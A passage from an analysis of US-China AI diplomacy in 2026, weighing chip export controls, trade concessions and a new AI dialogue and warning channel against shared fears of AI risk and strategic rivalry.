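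Beijing most wants looser chip controls, which Roytburg lists among Xi's top requests for the September visit. According to Stanciuc, however, the New York talks left out export controls. Ng reports that Washington tightened its limits on advanced AI chips just before the Shenzhen meeting, and that Xi still called for closer cooperation on safety. China therefore agreed to the AI dialogue and the channel without getting chips in return. It did get tariff cuts and a longer trade truce in the same package, which may have been partly in exchange for the AI agreement, though neither side linked them to AI.

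China also gained standing. Bessent described the two countries as "the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers in the world", and a Chinese scholar told state radio that their dialogue would provide "dual-engine" leadership for global AI governance. Foreign minister Wang Yi said after the visit that reciprocity means neither side stands above the other, and that fairness includes "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage", according to Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). Wang was speaking about the whole relationship, but the phrase seems to fit AI at least as well as any other field, and it comes close to a formal objection to the commanding lead that Anthropic recommends.

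### Shared danger or rivalry

Bessent thinks China's own open models have made it more worried about AI. He told Brown that the Chinese "didn't realize how powerful their open source models are", and that the Kimi incident helped change their minds. This account suits Bessent because it makes American concerns about Chinese models look justified, but it also fits what Beijing did next. In October it proposed banning the export of malware tools, and its export draft cites the risk that AI could escape control.

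China has not proposed a worldwide cap on AI training. This counts against the most cynical view of its motives, that it uses safety only to hold back the United States, because a government with that aim would want a cap. It doesn't show that fear of catastrophe drives Chinese policy, because a government that feared catastrophe enough would also want one.

Concern about shared danger therefore explains the warning channel and the exchange on testing better than rivalry does, but rivalry is the better explanation for why neither government has accepted a limit on how capable its models may become. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both sides want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes "aggressive action together" very difficult. The dialogue's planned exchange on how to test models before release could still make a later limit easier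 to agree on, because the two governments can't set a ceiling on dangerous abilities until they measure them in roughly the same way.
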